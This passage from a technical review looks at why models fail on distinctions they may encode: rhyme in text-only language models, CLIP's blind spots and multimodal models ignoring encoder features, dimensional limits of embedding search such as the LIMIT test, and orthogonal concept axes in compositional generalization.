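| Explanation | Linear probe on new words | Steering | Separating the letters | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing axis | At chance, as is a non-linear probe | No direction changes the rhyme as intended | Little change, unless tokenization caused the gap | Many examples needed before new words improve |
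| Lost at the input | At chance for the affected words | Works only for other words | Large improvement | Helps mainly with words in the training set |
| Stored non-linearly | Poor, but a non-linear probe succeeds | Unreliable along a straight line, better along a curve | Little change | New words can improve after few examples |
| Stored but unused | Good, even where the model answers wrongly | Little effect on the task that fails | Little change | New words can improve after few examples |
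| Overlap | Good until the other concept varies | Changes both concepts | Little change | Improves, but may affect the other concept |
| Output habit | Good, even where the model answers wrongly | Works once it is strong enough to outweigh the habit | Little change | Few examples needed, or only a different prompt |

These are tendencies rather than strict consequences, and several explanations can be true at once. Steering can also fail because the researchers chose a poor direction, as Sadeghi and Becker showed by comparing probing and steering directions. The most useful evidence is a probe's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, because high accuracy there is direct evidence against a missing axis.

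### What the evidence on rhyme favors

Text-only models very likely have some information about how words sound, at least for common English words. McLaughlin and colleagues' vowel swaps showed that even Llama 3.2 1B has directions for speech sounds that affect its rhymes. GPT-4o is a different and probably much larger model, so it may not have the same directions, but it would be surprising if it lacked information that a one-billion-parameter model had learned.

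McLaughlin and colleagues' manual check comes closest to looking inside a model when it fails. In 25 of the 45 runs in which Llama had no correct rhyme among its ten most likely words, the attention head that carries sound still promoted tokens that sounded right. A missing axis can't explain these 25 failures, because information about the sound had reached the end of the prompt but didn't determine the output. It could explain some of the other 20, but so could a head that attended to the wrong word.

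Two other results suggest that models don't use some of the information they encode about sound. Kim and Lee's article direction barely affected answers about vowel sounds, and most of the models in Ji and colleagues' study could hardly compare tones that probes could detect. But information about tone may also be partly missing, because the probes detected tone less well than consonants and vowels.

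The evidence that rhyme information is lost at the input is mixed. Separating the letters of English words made rhyme easier to decode but didn't reliably improve the models' answers, as it should have if tokenization were the main problem.

Output habits matter in the German translations. GPT-5's score ranged from 0.01 to 0.72 depending on the prompt, while its weights stayed the same, so whatever directions it has for German sounds were present throughout. But the prompt can't explain the whole gap between the models and human translators, because even the best models scored well below people when asked to rhyme.

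Nobody has properly tested whether overlap explains these failures. Besides "soft", the best hint that it does is the unexpected "ee" sound that appeared when McLaughlin and colleagues changed the vowel of "store". Researchers could check whether mistakes are more common when one vowel's probe overlaps more with another vowel's representation.

For English rhyme, then, unused information and competing demands fit the failures better than a missing axis does. A missing axis is more plausible for rare words, unusual types of rhyme and languages with little training data. Researchers could test this explanation on the models in the Potemkin study, several of which have public weights, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They would train a probe on some word pairs and test it on new pairs that the model had misjudged.

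### Why successful fine-tuning doesn't settle the question

If a model learns to judge rhymes after a few thousand training examples, it is tempting to conclude that training supplied an axis it had lacked. But fine-tuning can also connect an existing direction to the output or remove a bias. Let *r* be 1 for rhymes and −1 for other pairs, and suppose a model's preference for "yes" over "no" is

0.5*r* + 2.

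The preference is 2.5 for rhymes and 1.5 for other pairs, so the model always answers "yes" and gets half of a balanced test right. If fine-tuning reduces the constant from 2 to 0, the preference becomes 0.5 for rhymes and −0.5 for other pairs, and every answer is correct. Accuracy doubles without any change in the direction for *r*.

Suppose another model has no information about *r*, and its preference for "yes" is always 2. Fine-tuning would have to change its earlier layers so that they compute *r* from the two words. Its accuracy could also rise from 50% to 100%, so we can't tell from the scores before and after fine-tuning which of the two changes took place.

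Fine-tuning can also teach a model a written procedure, as Liao and Shi did by training one on phonetic transcriptions. The transcriptions may have given the model a better way to use what it had already learned about pronunciation.

A probe trained on the hidden states before fine-tuning would provide better evidence. If it could already separate new pairs, the axis wasn't missing. If both linear and non-linear probes failed before fine-tuning but succeeded afterward on words outside the training set, the case for a new representation would be much stronger. The researchers should still fine-tune a copy with random weights, as Cullhed and Thörn Cleland did for Greek meter, to see how much a model can learn from the training examples alone.

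Improvements from a prompt are more informative, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares prompting with further training on questions about what people in a story think. Models were often better at recognizing a character's mental state than at applying it, but the gap varied in size, and in one test a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Worked examples in the prompt and further training each closed part of the gap. Where examples alone were enough, the models must already have had most of what they needed.

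GPT-4o's improvement on Greek rhymes after it reasoned step by step supports the same conclusion, if the scoring was accurate. But step-by-step reasoning also lets a model write out the syllables of each word and then compare what it has written. Its weights must contain enough information about Greek pronunciation to do this, but the hidden states for the original words may still have lacked a direction for the rhyme.

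## Missing and overlapping dimensions in image and search embeddings

The missing-axis explanation is easier to test with image and search models than with rhyme. Many of these models reduce a whole picture or document to one vector, so researchers can check whether two inputs that should have different vectors do.

The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a picture and its caption vectors with a high cosine similarity. To classify a picture, one compares its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Many multimodal language models also use CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures. A small adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes along with the question.

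### Pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, suspected that multimodal models inherit blind spots from CLIP. To find them, they searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs" and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both pictures, so guessing would score 25%.

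People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Among the multimodal models of late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on the pairs.

The questions fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues tested ten CLIP-type models on matching pictures to captions in each group. Larger models and more training data helped with only two groups, color and the state of an object. The largest model, with five billion parameters, matched 33.3% of the pairs. In two multimodal models that use CLIP's encoder, scores across the nine groups correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. This fits the idea that these models inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but nine data points are few, and some groups may be hard for any model.

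Two pictures can have a cosine of 0.95 even when the embedding has an axis for the feature that distinguishes them. Suppose two pictures of a dog have the vectors (0.987, 0.158) and (0.987, −0.158), where the first coordinate represents everything they share and the second represents the way the dog faces. Their cosine is 0.974 − 0.025 ≈ 0.95, but a cutoff at zero on the second coordinate separates them. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes the related point that two pictures with opposite labels may share enough other concepts to justify their similarity.

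### One vector or 576

A more direct test keeps CLIP's image encoder but changes the component that processes its output. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model with the same image encoder and weights. One test used pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

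| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, single pictures | 49.0% | 96.6% | 50% |
| Left or right, both pictures of a pair | 1.9% | 93.2% | 25% |
| Tong and colleagues' questions, both pictures of a pair | 14.0% | 36.0% | 25% |

CLIP's 1.9% is far worse than guessing. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart chooses the same caption for both and is right about exactly one, which gives it 50% on single pictures and 0% on pairs. CLIP's scores are very close to these, so its comparison of pictures with captions is almost completely insensitive to left and right.

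The encoder still extracts the information, since LLaVA couldn't score 93.2% without it. CLIP's comparison uses one vector for the whole picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that received only the single vector, it scored 8.7% on the left/right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a version they trained the same way with all the patches. An axis can therefore be missing, or at least unusable, in one part of a model while the information is available in another.

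Fine-tuning didn't repair CLIP's comparison, even when the researchers added captions with "left" and "right" swapped, though they didn't train the image encoder. But a single vector can represent the distinction. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA into an encoder that produces one vector from a picture and a question together. It matched 95.1% of the left/right pairs, but none when it wasn't given the question. One vector has to leave out most of a picture's details, and the question determines which ones it keeps.

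LLaVA's 36% on Tong and colleagues' questions shows that CLIP's encoder extracts more than CLIP's own score suggests. LLaVA still fails on most of the pairs, and those failures could come from either the encoder or the language model.

### Information that the language model ignores

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hidden in plain sight* that the language model is usually to blame. They tested four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, each on its own and then, with its weights unchanged, as part of a multimodal model. In the matching tasks, for example, one picture has a marked point and the other has four candidate points. To test the encoder alone, they picked the candidate whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's. These are the results for CLIP.

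| Task | Encoder alone | Multimodal model | Multimodal model with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

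On most tasks, the multimodal model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but the model built on it wasn't the best on any of them.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. The same direct comparisons still mostly worked on vectors from the adapter and the language model's layers, though performance sometimes dropped sharply in the final layer. Adjusting the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model on 5,000 examples generally helped more than fine-tuning the same number of weights in the encoder or the adapter, and it increased attention to the marked points.

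The comparison favors the encoders somewhat. In the matching tasks, the researchers supplied the locations of the points and the right operation, while the language model had to find the marks and work out what to compare. For depth, they also trained a network to read the encoder's output. So the results show the information was available, but not that it was easy for the language model to use.

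Fu and colleagues' results explain errors about depth and matching points, where the encoder's patch vectors contain the answer. Tong and colleagues' explanation fits best when a system has only the single vector, as in CLIP's own comparisons. Fu and colleagues didn't test the CLIP-blind pairs, so their results don't rule out real gaps in the encoder for those pairs.

Newer models also fail to use visual information. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a Qwen model on rendered scenes in which vertical position was a misleading cue to depth. A readout from the model's representations of the objects was correct for 99.0% of the scenes, but the model's answers were correct for only 42.8%. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied pictures with an unexpected number of something, for which models often give the familiar number.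 In 62.5% of such errors by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on a middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. The probe was non-linear, so this doesn't show that the model represented the count as a direction.

According to *Blinded by Language*, multimodal models score 10 to 15% below their own image encoders at recognizing objects but considerably above them at counting and understanding relations, so the language model isn't always the weak part.

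### Sets of documents that no query can return

The image tests checked whether a vector represented a particular distinction. A separate problem in search is that a space can have too few dimensions for all the distinctions users might want.

A search system based on embeddings stores one vector per document, turns each query into a vector, and returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. Take four documents in two dimensions, A at (0, 1), B at (1, 0), C at (0, −1) and D at (−1, 0). A query (*x*, *y*) gives them the scores *y*, *x*, −*y* and −*x*. With *k* = 2, the query (1, 1) returns A and B. No query can return A and C, because both *y* and −*y* would have to be larger than both *x* and −*x*, but one of *y* and −*y* is always zero or less, and one of *x* and −*x* is always zero or more.

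No arrangement on the circle solves this. The two best documents for a query are always neighbors, so queries can return only four of the six pairs when there are four documents, and only 46 of the 1,035 pairs when there are 46. A third dimension is enough for four documents. If they are at the corners of a tetrahedron, every pair has a query that returns it.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit of this kind. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every set of *k* documents has a query for which each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. If there are *n* documents and *N* possible sets of *k*, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

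*d* ≥ log *N* / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different sets, and let *i* be a document only in the first and *j* a document only in the second. The first set's query favors *i* over *j* by at least 2γ, and the second set's query favors *j* over *i* by at least as much.
2. The difference between the two queries therefore has an inner product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two documents. The documents are at most 2 apart, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart.
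3. Balls of radius γ around the *N* queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the *d*th power of the radius, so *N* is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)*ᵈ*, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

With γ = 0.1, which the researchers consider typical, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to be able to return any set of 100 documents from a million. It needs at least 6,177 to return any set of 1,000 from a billion, while the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. No one needs every set of 1,000 documents, since nearly all would be meaningless, but Weller and colleagues argue that the number of sets people may ask for keeps growing because queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" combine conditions freely.

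The limit depends on the margin by which relevant documents must outscore the others. If any margin is enough, about 2*k* dimensions work for any number of documents, but the vectors may need unlimited precision. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions the best possible embeddings need grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

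Having too few dimensions is a different problem from missing a concept. In the example with four documents, exchanging B and C makes A and C neighbors, so a query can now return that pair, but no query can return A and B anymore. Any single pair can be returned under some arrangement, but no arrangement works for all pairs at once. If an embedding instead left out one concept, such as who likes apples, queries about apples would fail however the documents were arranged, and adding one direction would fix them.

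*With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that search models have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple probes can predict these blind spots. The paper attributes them to the limit on dimensions, but predictable failures on particular entities look more like missing information.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether real models run into the limit. Each of its 50,000 documents lists a few things one person likes, and its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?" Each query has exactly two correct answers, all drawn from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them.

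The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. A smaller version contains only the 46 people. The table shows how many of the right documents appeared among the first two and the first 20 results.

| System | First 2 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4% | 43% |
| E5-Mistral, cut to 32 dimensions | 7.9% | 56.2% |
| E5-Mistral, all 4,096 dimensions | 29.5% | 85.2% |
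| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25, which matches words | 97.8% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 documents as text. BM25's score depends on shared words, and it fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms.

E5-Mistral did better with more dimensions, but a shortage of dimensions can't explain why it failed with 4,096. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of training a model to produce them, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. A model they fine-tuned on the test queries placed 98.4% of the right documents in the top ten with only 32 dimensions. Fine-tuning on similar queries about other items raised this figure to at most 2.8%. So a good arrangement of the vectors exists, but the models don't learn a general way to produce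 it.

Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the small version of LIMIT points to other weaknesses. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that later studies also found that geometry is not the main difficulty in LIMIT, and that search models often do much worse on realistic tests than the positions of their document vectors allow. The theorem is correct, but LIMIT is poor evidence that current models have reached the bound the theorem sets.

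Using several vectors per document avoids some of these problems, much as the 576 patch vectors did for pictures. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs queries and documents for which single vectors would need exponentially many dimensions, while a moderate number of vectors per document is enough.

### Orthogonal axes and new combinations

A model can also make mistakes because its concept axes overlap, even if it has enough dimensions and an axis for every concept. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what properties an encoder's vectors need for classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. For example, classifiers trained on pictures of cats indoors, dogs indoors and cats in snow should be able to recognize a dog in snow.

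They assume a fixed encoder, concepts with two values each, and one linear classifier per concept that learns by gradient descent. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** For every combination of values, some vector makes the classifiers give that combination.
- **Transferability:** The classifiers are right about every combination, including those they didn't train on.
- **Stability:** Training on a different valid set of combinations gives the same probabilities for every picture.

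A valid training set can contain just over half of all combinations, or just one combination and those that differ from it in a single concept. Under these conditions, every picture's vector must be a sum with one part per concept, and the steps that change different concepts must be orthogonal. For animals and settings, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a straight boundary can separate the examples, gradient descent approaches the one with the widest gap between the two groups.
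2. Stability requires all the training pictures to lie at the edge of this gap. The cat indoors and the cat in snow are then equally far from the boundary, so the step from indoors to snow is orthogonal to the classifier's weights.
3. The weights point along the shortest line between the groups, which is the step from cat to dog.
4. The step from cat to dog is therefore orthogonal to the step from indoors to snow.

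In a made-up example where the steps overlap, the step from cat to dog is (2, 0) and the step from indoors to snow is (−1.5, 2), so they are 127° apart. The classifier trains on the first three pictures in the table. The closest cat to the dog is the one indoors, so the cutoff that leaves the widest gap between the cats and the dog is 1 on the first coordinate.

| Picture | Vector | First coordinate (cutoff 1) | Component along (0.8, 0.6) (cutoff 0.8) |
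|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | 0, cat | 0, cat |
| Dog indoors | (2, 0) | 2, dog | 1.6, dog |
| Cat in snow | (−1.5, 2) | −1.5, cat | 0, cat |
| Dog in snow | (0.5, 2) | 0.5, **cat** | 1.6, dog |

The classifier labels the dog in snow a cat because snow moves every picture 1.5 units towards "cat". The direction (0.8, 0.6) separates all four pictures perfectly, so the axis isn't missing. Training on both dog pictures and the indoor cat would have produced that direction. Whether the classifier works depends on which combinations it is trained on, and this is the instability that Uselis and colleagues rule out. If the step to snow were (0, 2), either training set would give the right answer.

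A suitable probe can read overlapping concepts exactly, but overlap can still matter because training on a few combinations may not find that probe. The ordinary inner product is the right one to use here because gradient descent uses it to measure the gap.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions if every combination must be readable. Superposition can store more than *k* concepts in *k* dimensions only because few of them are active at once.

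They tested how closely real encoders fit the theory, using models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families and three sets of pictures in which concepts such as shape, size and color vary separately. They estimated a component for each concept value by averaging the embeddings of the pictures with that value. Sums of these components explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the space, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained encoder. Encoders whose embeddings were closer to these sums also tended to classify new combinations of values more accurately after training on 10% of the combinations. This is only a correlation, and a better encoder might do well on both measures for other reasons.

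Steps that changed the same concept had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.55, while steps that changed different concepts averaged 0.09 to 0.12. The untrained encoder averaged 0.32 for different concepts, so training seems to reduce overlap. But the trained encoders are still less orthogonal than chance, since random directions in 768 dimensions, a common size for such encoders, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. The word "requires" in the title applies to perfect, stable generalization, and these models generalize fairly well without meeting the conditions exactly.

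Some errors occur even with orthogonal axes. If a picture's vector is the sum of *m* orthogonal object directions, scaled to length 1, its cosine with each direction is 1/√*m*, which falls from 1 for one object to 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found a similar decline in CLIP. With more than six to eight objects, pictures of random noise were about as close to the objects' labels as the real pictures were.

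A sum also loses the relations between objects. "Mug" plus "plate" gives the same vector whichever object is on the left, so a model needs either another component to represent the arrangement or separate vectors for different places in the picture. Uselis and colleagues leave these relations out of their theory.
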